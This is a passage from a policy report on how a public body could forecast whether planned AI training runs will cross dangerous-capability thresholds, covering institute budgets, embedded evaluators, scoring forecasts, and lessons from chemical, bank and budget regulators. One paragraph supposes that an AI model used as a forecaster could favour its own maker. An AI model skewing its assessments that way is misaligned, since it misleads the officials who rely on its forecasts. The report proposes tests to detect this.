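The size of the team depends more on the range of skills it needs than on the amount of work. If a forecast of one run takes 20 person-weeks, somewhat less than METR needed at Anthropic, six forecasts a year would keep fewer than three people busy. The three-person team once proposed for Britain could have handled the reports but would have lacked some of the necessary skills.

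Governments already hire people to study trends in AI. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a job advertisement copied by IT Jobs Watch, describes a British post whose holder may lead work on "AI capability trends and forecasts", using methods such as expert interviews and test results. That person could help forecast a particular run, but would need colleagues who can tell whether the training plan makes sense.

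### What the existing institutes could afford

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-equipped candidate. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its research staff grew quickly, from a single AI researcher in the responsible department in June 2023 to over 30 at the institute less than a year later, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

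The AI Security Institute's pay is high for the civil service but low for the AI industry. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, nearly half the pay is a special allowance for technical skills, and the institute makes pension contributions only on the rest.

The American center, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Ordinary federal salaries are capped just under $200,000. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has also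 stopped publishing its research.

The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it is part of the European Commission and shares the Commission's budget and pay scales. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but their work ranges from supporting AI research to enforcing the AI Act, so only some of them test models.

The table compares four possible costs with the British and American budgets, at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. The staff costs include pensions but not offices or payroll taxes.

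| Item | Cost | Share of CAISSI's budget | Share of the UK institute's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own small runs, up to 10^23 FLOP | $260,000 | 3% | 0.3% |
| A series as large as the developer's, up to 10^24 FLOP | $2.6 million | 26% | 3% |
| Twenty staff a year at the UK institute's top rate | $4.3 million | 43% | 5% |
| The same twenty, with the seven training specialists at $1 million each | $9.8 million | 98% | 11% |

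Britain could start a forecasting team within its existing budget. CAISSI could afford the small runs, but it could afford the staff only by giving up nearly everything else. Khan (2026) reached a similar conclusion about testing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. A draft House bill implied roughly $100 million a year for the American center, but Khan thought that even at that level the main constraints would be the cost of scarce experts and of classified computing facilities, since running tests takes comparatively little computation.

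OpenAI proposed in a blueprint that the center test the most capable models before release, but that a developer could release its model anyway if the center missed its deadline. Khan objected that this rule would constrain developers least when the center was busiest. A forecasting law would have the same flaw if the developer's forecast took effect whenever officials were late, because developers would then benefit from an understaffed body. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead, which would also suit forecasts if it were short enough not to leave a cluster idle.

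### Four ways to get the people

The body can employ its own staff, borrow people from industry, pay outside groups, or place evaluators inside the companies.

| Arrangement | Knowledge | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | Good when hired, but soon out of date | Strong toward companies, weaker toward ministers | Strong |
| Secondees from industry | The most current | Weak on their employer and its rivals | Weak |
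| Contracted outside groups | Good on tests, poor on training plans | Depends on their other clients | Strong if they never see a plan |
| Embedded evaluators | Deep, but about one company | Depends on who pays and who can remove them | Strong for the company, weak for the body's tests |

Civil servants answer to political superiors, even though they have no employer in the industry to please. ABC News reported that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the center might change or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more money. In October three senior CAISSI officials were due to move to the White House and report to the president's science and cyber advisers (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing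 The Information). A forecast is easier to distort than a test result, because changing an assumption about post-training by a few points can look like honest judgment.

A statute would help. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would put the American center into law and authorize its funding. A law covering forecasts should also give the head a fixed term and require the team to record its estimate before any minister sees it.

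Requiring security clearance makes recruiting harder. The UK AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but its cyber team requires a clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years. A similar requirement could exclude many of the people who have carried out large pretraining runs, because they live in California.

Staff on secondment would fill the knowledge gap fastest. OpenAI's blueprint favors temporary "tours of duty" in government, along with the quick hiring rules Congress allowed for the CHIPS semiconductor plant subsidy program. Khan noted that those rules speed up hiring but don't close the pay gap. Khan also considered a revolving door "close to unavoidable" because hardly anyone outside the leading companies has the expertise, and pointed out that the blueprint offered no safeguards against it.

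Borrowing staff from developers creates a worse conflict of interest in forecasting than in testing. An engineer on loan from one developer shouldn't see a rival's plan or judge the plan of the company they will return to, which leaves no current plan for them to work on. They could still build the forecasting method, try it on old runs and train the permanent staff. Borrowing staff from another government avoids the commercial conflict, and the British and Canadian institutes agreed in 2024 to make such exchanges possible. But a developer would have to consent to a second country reading its plan.

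Outside groups are most useful for work that doesn't involve the training plan. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test Scale AI built to help agencies judge the risks models pose in chemistry. A forecasting body could use such a test to define a threshold without showing the contractor a training plan. It would still have to check the contractor's ties to AI developers; Meta, for example, trains large models and bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

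The case for hiring contractors to make the forecasts is weaker. Khan argued that governments certify private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do, and that with about five leading developers, officials could do the work faster and more independently than private assessors. There would be even fewer large runs to forecast than models to test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

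In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several organizations would monitor figures that include AI's share of the research and the division of compute, both of which a forecaster would want.

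Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to employees. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, or at least twenty times CAISSI's budget. METR's team of six followed in October, and Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

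These evaluators know the one company they work in better than anyone else could, but their independence is doubtful. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better but said neither exists yet. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

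SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges thought the rules for accountants would disqualify many of those staff.

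Despite those ties, METR published a review in May 2026 of Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this argument (METR, 2026). The review is good evidence of METR's honesty, but Gyges's point about power still holds. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, a company that had only volunteered access could withdraw it after a bad review.

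Access doesn't settle every question. METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to put it together. EconoTimes cited Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Embedding creates a secrecy problem for the evaluators too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' private information poorly. If a forecaster loaded the set of network break-ins onto a developer's machine, the developer could train its model on them, and the model's score would no longer be valid evidence of whether it had reached the threshold.

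A mixture of staff would probably work best. Permanent public employees would make the forecast, contractors would build the tests, and secondees would work only with old data. A few of the public employees would also work inside each company to confirm that its stated plan is accurate. They would have a legal right of entry and be paid by the government, which would be much closer to bank supervision than Anthropic's present arrangement is.

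### How much AI models could do

AI models could take over much of the technical work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Refitting a developer's scaling law and rerunning a forecast under fifty different assumptions are the same kind of task.

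CORE-Bench doesn't test whether models can choose the assumptions well. A model has as few past cases to learn from as a person does when judging how much post-training will add. Abaluck's comparison also suggests caution, because the best models still trailed proven human forecasters on public questions. So the body should let models do the calculations now, but let them set probabilities only after they have matched its own staff on the same runs.

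Many of the best models come from the companies whose runs the body would forecast. If officials send one developer's plan to a model on a rival's servers, they give the plan to the rival. To avoid this, they would have to run a model on government machines. They could use a proprietary model whose developer supplied the weights under contract, or an open-weight model, which might be weaker.

A model could also favor its maker, whether or not anyone intended it to. Officials can test for this by giving it the same plan several times under different company names. If the forecast drops by five points when the plan carries the maker's name, they shouldn't use that model to assess that company's plans. The test won't catch a model that recognizes its maker's methods in the plan, so the body should also compare forecasts from several developers' models.

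Mistakes that the official forecast shares with the developer's are harder to detect than independent ones. Suppose each forecast has a typical error of 8 index points. If the errors are independent, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of 5.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both teams consulted the same AI model, the average has a typical error of 7.6, so the second forecast adds almost no accuracy. Officials would see two forecasts that agree and feel more confident than they should. The body's staff should therefore write down their own estimate before they consult a model.

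### How long a track record takes

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (p − o)^2

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the model crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The body averages the score over all its forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who believes the chance is 40 percent gets the best expected score by saying 40 percent, so the score gives forecasters no reason to report a number they don't believe.

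For the example run, two competent forecasters who disagreed about post-training estimated chances of 40 percent and 16 percent. Suppose the true chance is 40 percent for this run and others like it.

| | Model crosses (40% of runs) | Model doesn't cross (60% of runs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for saying 40% | 0.3600 | 0.1600 | 0.2400 |
| Score for saying 16% | 0.7056 | 0.0256 | 0.2976 |
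| Lead of the better forecaster | 0.3456 | −0.1344 | 0.0576 |

The better forecaster loses on most runs and wins by a lot on the rest. The lead has a standard deviation of

(0.3456 + 0.1344) × √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.235.

After n runs, the standard error of the average lead is 0.235 ÷ √n. A common standard of evidence is a lead of two standard errors, which requires

n = (2 × 0.235 ÷ 0.0576)^2 ≈ 67 runs.

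At six comparable runs a year, that takes 11 years. Even then, the better forecaster's lead would, by chance, fall below two standard errors about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of a lead of at least two standard errors, the body would need about 134 runs, which would take 22 years, and by then the methods it started with would no longer be in use.

Real runs provide less information than this calculation assumes, because a surprise such as reasoning models affects several companies at once. Asking more questions about each run also adds limited information, because one surprise can affect many of the answers. If the body forecasts ten abilities for every model and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten forecasts provide about as much information as two independent ones.

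The body should therefore also be scored on its predictions of loss and of the capability index. A yes-or-no result discards most of the information in a run, since a model that falls one point short of a threshold counts the same as one that falls thirty points short. For a forecaster who is always off by b in the same direction, with a random error of s on top, the number of runs needed to reach two standard errors on squared error is

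n = (4 × s ÷ b)^2.

The two forecasters above predicted index scores of 160 and 166, with a random error of 8 points. If b is 6, telling them apart takes 29 runs, or about five years instead of 11. Forecasts of loss can reveal a bad method much sooner. With a random error of 0.03, a forecaster who was always 0.03 too high would be detectable after 16 runs, and one who was always 0.10 too high after two.

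These numbers also show whether the body's stated uncertainty is accurate. About nine in ten results should fall inside its 90 percent ranges. If five of the first twelve fell outside, officials would know within two years that the ranges were almost certainly too narrow, because chance alone would produce that many misses less than once in two hundred tries.

A good score on loss doesn't prove that the forecasts of dangerous abilities are accurate. To test the whole method in a reasonable time, the body has to forecast the results of finished runs. If six developers each supplied the original plans for a dozen such runs and withheld the results, the team would have 72 cases. At three working days per case, one person would need about a year to forecast them all.

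Developers shouldn't choose which past runs are used to test the forecasters, because they may leave out those that surprised them. Each developer should give the body a full list of its runs, including those for abandoned and unreleased models, and the body should pick from it at random. The forecasters also must not recognize the models. A former employee may remember how a run turned out, and an AI model may have read about it in training. Removing names and dates helps a little with well-known models, but unreleased models are much better for these tests. An AI forecaster should have finished training before the results existed.

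Someone outside the team should score its forecasts and compare them with a straight-line extrapolation of the index. If the team can't beat that line on 72 past runs, its forecasts aren't ready to trigger legal duties. Beating it shows only that the team understands the methods of the past few years, so its live forecasts need a separate record. That record will be missing results for some high forecasts. If a high forecast leads a developer to drop network security from its reinforcement learning plan, for example, the original forecast lapses and nobody finds out whether it was right. The scorer should publish a count of these cases and still score the loss forecast, since the change will hardly have affected the loss.

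## How three other regulators use their own forecasts

Officials in other fields already have to predict things they can't yet measure, and their predictions have consequences for companies and governments. Before anyone manufactures a new chemical, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) predicts whether it will be harmful. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, predicts how much money large banks would lose in a severe recession. In the euro area, an independent body must produce or endorse the economic forecast behind each government's budget. EPA and the Federal Reserve make their own forecasts, while most of the euro-area bodies endorse someone else's.

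### Chemicals that nobody has made yet

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make a new industrial chemical in the United States must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. The notice gives the chemical's structure, the planned production volume, the intended uses, the likely exposure of workers and any test results the company already has. The company doesn't have to run tests first and often has no results to send, so EPA's staff may have to judge from little more than the chemical's structure whether it will poison fish.

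The staff first estimate basic physical properties, such as log P, which measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. Each extra point means ten times more readily. Chemists can estimate log P by adding up measured constants for each fragment of the molecule. The staff can then estimate the chemical's toxicity to fish by putting log P into a formula fitted to test results for similar chemicals. For harms such as cancer, they rely more on judgment, and look for well-studied relatives of the new chemical and for fragments known to cause trouble. An error in the first estimate carries over into the next, as it does when a forecaster uses a model's predicted loss to predict its index score, and then uses that score to predict a particular skill.

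EPA screens the notices this way and prepares a detailed assessment only when the screening suggests a significant risk. If the predicted risk is serious, the agency can restrict the chemical or demand tests. The company can submit its own test data, but until it does, EPA bases its decision on its own forecast. Before 2016, a company could start manufacturing if EPA did nothing within the review period. Congress then changed the law, and companies now have to wait for EPA to make a finding.

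Confidentiality is simpler for chemicals than for AI. EPA staff see the whole notice, but the company can ask the agency to keep the chemical's exact identity secret and publish only a generic name. Most confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them, and companies generally can't use them to withhold health and safety studies.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a joint project with the European Commission. European rules at the time required companies to submit a basic set of test results before they sold a new chemical. EPA staff predicted the properties of 144 of these chemicals from their structures, and the two sides compared the predictions with the tests. The table gives the results from the final report, EPA (1993). For the three physical properties and for toxicity to fish and water fleas, a prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor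 of ten of the test result.

| Property | Predictions that agreed with the test | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Log P | About 60% | Worst for certain classes of chemical |
| Vapor pressure | 63% | Both ways |
| Solubility in water | 68% | Both ways |
| Biodegradability | 93% | Not reported |
| Short-term effects, such as skin irritation | 78% to 88% | Not reported |
| Mutagenicity (damage to genes) | 94% | Six harmful chemicals rated low |
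| Systemic toxicity (harm from repeated doses) | 57% | Too low for 30%, too high for 14% |
| Toxicity to fish | 82% | Too high for 11%, too low for 7% |
| Toxicity to water fleas | 71% | Too high for 16%, too low for 13% |

The most worrying result is for systemic toxicity, which EPA underestimated twice as often as it overestimated. Of the 41 chemicals that EPA rated too low, 26 were off by only one step on a five-step scale. But the agency concluded that it should treat predictions of systemic toxicity with caution and consider requiring a repeated-dose test wherever people would have moderate or high exposure.

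The reported 94 percent agreement for mutagenicity is correct only if 12 disputed cases count as successes. The prediction and the test initially disagreed for 21 of the 144 chemicals, which is 85 percent agreement. EPA then argued that the test might be wrong in 12 of those 21 cases, because it used methods known to miss certain classes of chemical. EPA may well have been right, but forecasters who decide which results to disregard will tend to appear more accurate than they are.

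The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how often each outcome occurred. If 90 percent of the chemicals had failed the biodegradability test, someone who predicted failure every time would have scored 90 percent, close to EPA's 93. A forecasting body for AI would face the same problem if most models stayed below a threshold, which is one reason to compare its accuracy with that of a simple rule.

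Some of the apparent mistakes arose because EPA made its predictions for pure chemicals, while the European companies had tested their products more or less as sold. EPA noted that impurities could significantly affect the measured properties. Solvents, impurities and other measurement problems explained 30 of the 42 disagreements about vapor pressure and 26 of the 43 about solubility. A forecast for an AI model can go wrong in the same way if the forecasters assume the model will be tested alone and the testers get one with elaborate software around it.

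EPA concluded that its method was good at identifying chemicals that needed a closer look but weaker at predicting the exact type and level of harm. That seems fair. EPA sometimes predicted that the body would absorb little of a chemical that Europe had classified as toxic when swallowed, but it never predicted no absorption, so it would not have dropped any of those chemicals from review. For 66 of 143 chemicals, EPA staff also raised concern about at least one harm that the European tests left out, most often harm to a developing fetus or child. Nobody could check those warnings, because there were no test results to compare them with.

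The project's most useful finding for AI may be that the physical properties were the hardest to predict but among the cheapest to measure. EPA therefore recommended measuring them when they mattered to the decision. The equivalent for the example run would be to try the planned reinforcement learning on the developer's previous model.

Public comparisons of a regulator's whole set of predictions with test results seem to have been rare since then, and later evaluations have mostly covered single models or single kinds of harm. Regulators have kept using the method anyway. Walker, Jaworska and colleagues reviewed how agencies predict environmental effects from chemical structure and described EPA as having long been the most prominent user. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2010) worked on a much larger scale, publishing predictions for 49,292 substances, most of which had no test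 data. These predictions were only advice. The manufacturer or importer remained responsible for classifying the substance and could disagree with the government's prediction.

### Bank losses in an imaginary recession

Each year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession and calculates how it would affect the largest American banks. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent and share prices fall by 58 percent. The banks supply confidential data on their loans, securities and trading positions. The Federal Reserve runs the data through 21 models of its own, which project each bank's revenue, losses and capital over nine quarters.

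For most types of loan, the projected loss in a quarter is

loss = probability of default × share of the balance lost after default × balance owed.

If borrowers have a 2 percent chance of defaulting in a quarter, the bank loses 60 percent of what a defaulting borrower owes, and the balance is $50 billion, the projected loss is $600 million. The Federal Reserve subtracts losses from revenue to work out how far the bank's capital would fall. Capital is essentially the shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses first. Regulators express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

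The result sets a legal requirement called the stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of the ordinary minimum. Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

buffer = the larger of (projected fall in capital + four quarters of dividends) and 2.5 percent.

In the June 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall 1.6 points, from 12.8 to 11.2 percent. A bank with the same drop, $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, and annual dividends of 0.5 percent of those assets would need a buffer of $25 billion, because the drop and dividends add up to 2.1 percent and the floor is 2.5 percent. With the 2024 test's average drop of 2.8 points, the same bank would have needed $33 billion, so banks care a great deal about how the models work.

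The biggest banks also have to run the scenario through their own models. Supervisors use the results to judge how well a bank plans its capital, but the official projection sets the buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) lists seven principles for its models. The first is that projections should be "independent of firm projections". A bank that objects can ask for reconsideration. Goldman Sachs asked in 2024, and the Federal Reserve lowered the bank's buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 percent.

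The Federal Reserve's results will probably differ from a bank's own. The Federal Reserve assumes that a bank's balance sheet stays the same size throughout the recession, because otherwise the bank could "shrink to health" by refusing to lend. It also applies the same models to every bank and leaves out each bank's future strategy, so its test may underrate a bank that lends unusually carefully and overrate a careless one. The bank knows its own business better but has an incentive to project small losses.

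The gap is narrow on one important item, the money banks would set aside for bad loans. The Federal Reserve reported that its projected total is similar to the total projected by banks that use a newer accounting standard. This is only partly reassuring, because the official method looks four quarters ahead and the newer standard covers the whole life of a loan, so similar totals don't mean that the two sides agree about the underlying losses. Errors for individual banks can also cancel out. If the official figure is $5 billion too high for one bank and $5 billion too low for another, both banks' buffers will be wrong even though the total is right.

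Nobody can say how accurate the overall projections are, because the hypothetical recession they assume doesn't happen. Economists can only check parts of the models against earlier downturns. An AI forecasting body could compare most of its forecasts with actual results. Its forecasts would assume that the developer follows its plan, and developers usually do roughly what they planned.

The choice of scenario matters as much as the models. The Levy Economics Institute pointed out that the projected fall in capital shrank between 2024 and 2026 because the models projected more revenue, partly because of high interest rates, rather than smaller losses. High rates also reduce the value of assets that pay a fixed rate, a loss that the test largely misses. And the scenario always has rates falling as unemployment rises, so a bank could pass every year and still be badly exposed to a recession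 in which rates stayed high.

### Publishing the bank models

Until recently, the banks knew only roughly how the models worked. The Federal Reserve used to describe them in an appendix to each year's results. In 2019 it began to publish more about their structure and their most important variables, but still not enough for a bank to calculate its own buffer.

Keeping the models secret has some advantages. A bank that knows the formula can hold more of the assets whose risk the formula understates, and if every bank copies the official model, they will all miss the risks it misses. But secrecy also made a requirement worth billions of dollars hard to predict and harder to challenge. In December 2024 banking groups sued, arguing in a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* that the Federal Reserve was running the test "in violation of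 the Administrative Procedure Act and due process". That month, the Federal Reserve announced that it would propose to disclose the models.

The Federal Reserve made the two proposals in October 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), one covered the models and the process for changing them, and the other covered the scenarios for 2026. The Federal Reserve published the models' equations, variables and coefficients where applicable, along with the models' known weaknesses and the alternatives its staff had considered. It proposed to publish all this every year, invite comments on any material change, and answer the important ones before making the change. It also proposed to start each test from banks' positions on September 30 instead of December 31, to leave time for comments on the scenarios. The data would then be almost nine months old, instead of six,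 when the results came out in June.

Disclosure soon had another drawback, because the Federal Reserve left the models largely unchanged for the 2026 test while they were out for comment. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) also voted to keep the existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took the comments into account. Michael Barr, a member of its board, dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026). He had opposed public comment on the models because it "would cause the tests to stagnate", and he saw the freeze as proof. The June test went ahead but didn't change any bank's capital buffer requirement.

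The board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They are largely the same as the proposals. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest tests. It expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements, according to a Chinese news report on the vote (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

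Arithmetic gives the same figure. When a new test replaces the oldest one in a two-year average, the average moves by half the difference between them. If the results vary randomly, the yearly changes will be half as large as before. But if the results rise steadily, the average will be half a year behind.

Barr again cast the only vote against and warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test. In 2025, American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* had reported that Barr's alternative was to make the tests nonbinding and raise the minimum requirements instead. Supervisors could then change the models freely, because no bank's capital would depend directly on them. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, made a similar argument in 鲍's report and called the test an increasingly hollow exercise.

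An AI forecasting body should take Barr's first objection seriously. A year-old model of credit card defaults is probably still usable because banks change slowly, but a year-old formula for pretraining loss may not be, since training methods improve so fast. Averaging this year's forecast with last year's would be worse still. The best models' scores on the Epoch index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so the average would be about 7 points too low, an error almost as large as the standard deviation of the example run's forecast.

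The body could publish its general method and invite comments on it, but update the constants before each forecast without another round of comments. It could release the constants once they were out of date. Developers would know how officials make their forecasts, and outsiders could check past ones, although developers would have less certainty than banks now get.

### Endorsing the government's growth forecast

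Governments like optimistic growth forecasts. Faster growth means more tax revenue, so a finance minister who predicts it can promise more spending without appearing to borrow more. A common rule of thumb is that if a European economy turns out 1 percent smaller than expected, its deficit will be larger by about half a percent of GDP. EU rules therefore require an independent body to produce or endorse the forecasts behind each euro-area country's draft budget.

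Italy's independent Parliamentary Budget Office reviews the finance ministry's forecasts in two rounds. First, the ministry submits a "trend" forecast, which assumes no new measures. The Office comments, the ministry can revise its figures, and the Office decides whether to endorse them. They then repeat the process for the "policy" forecast, which includes the effects of the new budget. The Office's *Comments on the trend macroeconomic scenario (2019 EFD)* describes one such exchange.

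Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office uses its own model alongside the forecasts of three outside groups, CER, Prometeia and REF Ricerche. This panel works from the ministry's description of the budget and its assumptions about matters outside Italy's control, so differences in the results reflect differences in judgment. The Office then checks whether the ministry's figures fall within an acceptable range. Little of this needs to stay secret for long, because the government will publish its budget within weeks and the Office can publish its comments and letters afterward.

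In September 2018, the Parliamentary Budget Office endorsed a trend forecast of 1.2 percent growth for 2018 and 0.9 percent for 2019 (*Endorsement of trend macroeconomic scenario presented in the Update*). In October, Italy's new coalition government published a policy forecast of 1.5 percent for 2019, effectively claiming that its deficit-increasing budget would add 0.6 percentage points to growth in one year.

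The Office refused to endorse this. Its chairman, Pisauro (2018), wrote to the finance minister that the figures for 2019 lay "outside the range of acceptable values". Button (2018), in *Italy budget GDP forecasts are out and they're fairly reasonable*, compared them with a consensus of 1.1 percent and judged them possible. The two judgments are compatible, because growth of 1.5 percent could be possible without being a fair central estimate, which is what a budget has to be based on. A developer that submits the lowest defensible probability of a threshold crossing is doing something similar.

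The refusal wasn't binding. The minister, Giovanni Tria, had to go back to parliament for a second day to explain the forecast, but the coalition said it would not "backtrack" on its spending plans (Fonte and Scherer 2018, *Rome digs in over budget plan as pressure rises*). The government also suggested in its draft budget that other forecasters had used partial or obsolete information. In reply, the Parliamentary Budget Office's *DPB* pointed out that the Office and its panel had used the ministry's own assumptions and account of the budget. The accusation would have been much harder to answer if they had used different inputs.

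The European Commission, a more powerful institution, then noted that Italy had broken the endorsement rule and that its growth forecast was at serious risk of being too high. It asked for a new plan, but not only because of the forecast. According to EU IFIs (2019), a report from the network of such budget offices, the reason was how far the budget departed from what EU governments had recommended to Italy. In December, Italy sent a revised budget with a growth forecast of 1.0 percent for 2019. The ministry asked for another assessment, and the Parliamentary Budget Office (2018) ran its model again with the new assumptions.

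Italy's economy grew by about half a percent or less in 2019, depending on the revision of the statistics. The Office was right to refuse to endorse the 1.5 percent forecast, but the consensus forecast of 1.1 percent and the 0.9 percent that the Office had endorsed were also too high. This is only one year, and the government also passed a smaller budget than the one behind its October forecast. Still, an independent body can correct a politician's optimism and miss the optimism that all forecasters share.

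Economists who compare official growth forecasts with results have generally found that governments are too optimistic, particularly about later years. It is less clear how much endorsement helps, since the countries with the strongest independent bodies may be the ones that would have forecast carefully anyway. Much of the effect is also hidden, because a ministry that expects a refusal can lower its figures during the private exchange of comments, before the public sees them.

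Endorsement probably limits the bias without eliminating it. Suppose the acceptable range for growth is always 0.7 to 1.1 percent, and actual growth averages 0.9 percent. A government that forecasts 1.1 percent every year is always endorsed, but its forecasts are 0.2 percentage points too high on average. A narrower range would reduce the bias, but the independent body would have to reject more forecasts, including some that were right.

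### Where the comparisons fail

Chemistry supplies more past cases than AI, and they stay useful for much longer. A chemical tested in 1990 has the same properties today, so each test permanently improves predictions for related chemicals. Data from even a 2022 model is of little help in predicting one that a developer will train next year with different methods. EPA missed some of the mutagenic chemicals because they had no well-studied relatives, and the largest training runs nearly always lack them too. EPA can also ask for a test on a small sample of the chemical itself, but the small models that a developer trains before a large run are not samples of the large model.

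The bank models draw on an enormous number of loans, and a bank's total loss is a sum over many of them, so individual surprises tend to cancel out. Take 10,000 loans, each with a 3 percent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the standard deviation of the default rate is

√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0017,

or less than a fifth of a percentage point. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so the true uncertainty is larger, but a forecaster can learn a lot about it from past recessions. A forecast of whether one model will cross one threshold gets no such help, and only a handful of large runs take place each year.

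Mistakes about banks are also easier to correct. If the buffer turns out to be too small, the Federal Reserve can raise it and the bank can build up capital by cutting dividends, as long as the recession hasn't started. If officials underestimate a model and someone steals it, improving security afterward won't recover it.

The budget comparison comes closest in the number of cases, since each country produces only one growth figure a year. But growth usually stays within a few percentage points, economists have decades of statistics for most countries, and a national statistics office publishes the result even if the government dislikes it. Above all, there are many other forecasters, and the Italian office could ask three of them for a second opinion because the information they needed wasn't very sensitive. An AI developer will want as few people as possible to see its training plan, so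 a body that refuses to endorse the developer's forecast may have no outside forecaster to support its decision.

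## When the two forecasts disagree

Suppose the developer of the example run gives its model a 16 percent chance of completing half of the named network break-ins, and the forecasting body gives it 40 percent. The rule imposes legal duties, such as tests during the run, when the forecast chance is above 20 percent, so the duties apply only under the official forecast.

The disagreement matters only because the cutoff lies between the two numbers. At either figure, officials would warn network defenders and raise security, but would not delay the run. If the developer had forecast 22 percent, the disagreement would not have changed what anyone had to do. Officials should check whether a disagreement would change any action before they spend time on it.

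### Finding the cause

The developer predicts an index score of 160 and the body predicts 166. Both compare their prediction with the threshold of 168 and assume a standard deviation of 8 points. In the earlier calculation, the whole difference came from post-training. Real disagreements will probably have several causes, so suppose that this one has four.

To find them, the body's staff start with the developer's calculation and replace its assumptions with their own, one at a time.

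| Assumption replaced | Developer's version | Body's version | Points added | Score | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 160 | 16% |
| Declared inputs | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic | 1 | 161 | 19% |
| Efficiency | Methods of the small-run series | Two months of further improvement | 1 | 162 | 23% |
| Post-training gain | 7 points | 10 points | 3 | 165 | 35% |
| Threshold definition | Half a million tokens per attempt | A million tokens per attempt | 1 | 166 | 40% |

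The developer declared its compute assuming 16-bit arithmetic, but the body suspects the developer has switched to 8-bit, which would roughly double the compute and allow a larger model and more data. Under the developer's formula, doubling the compute lowers the predicted loss by about 0.01, equivalent to one index point.

The efficiency gap arises because the small-run series was two months old when the developer filed its plan. If research is going twice as fast as usual, as the developer estimates, two months of better methods are equivalent to about 1.8 times the compute, or roughly another index point. The forecasts also differ on the threshold because the official question allows a million tokens per attempt, while the developer assumed half a million. The body thinks the extra tokens will help the model about as much as one more index point would.

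Index points are better than percentage points for comparing the causes. The first one-point change in the table adds 3 percentage points to the chance of crossing the threshold and the last adds 5, only because the score is closer to the threshold by then. If the staff had replaced the assumptions in a different order, each cause's contribution would have changed in percentage points but hardly at all in index points.

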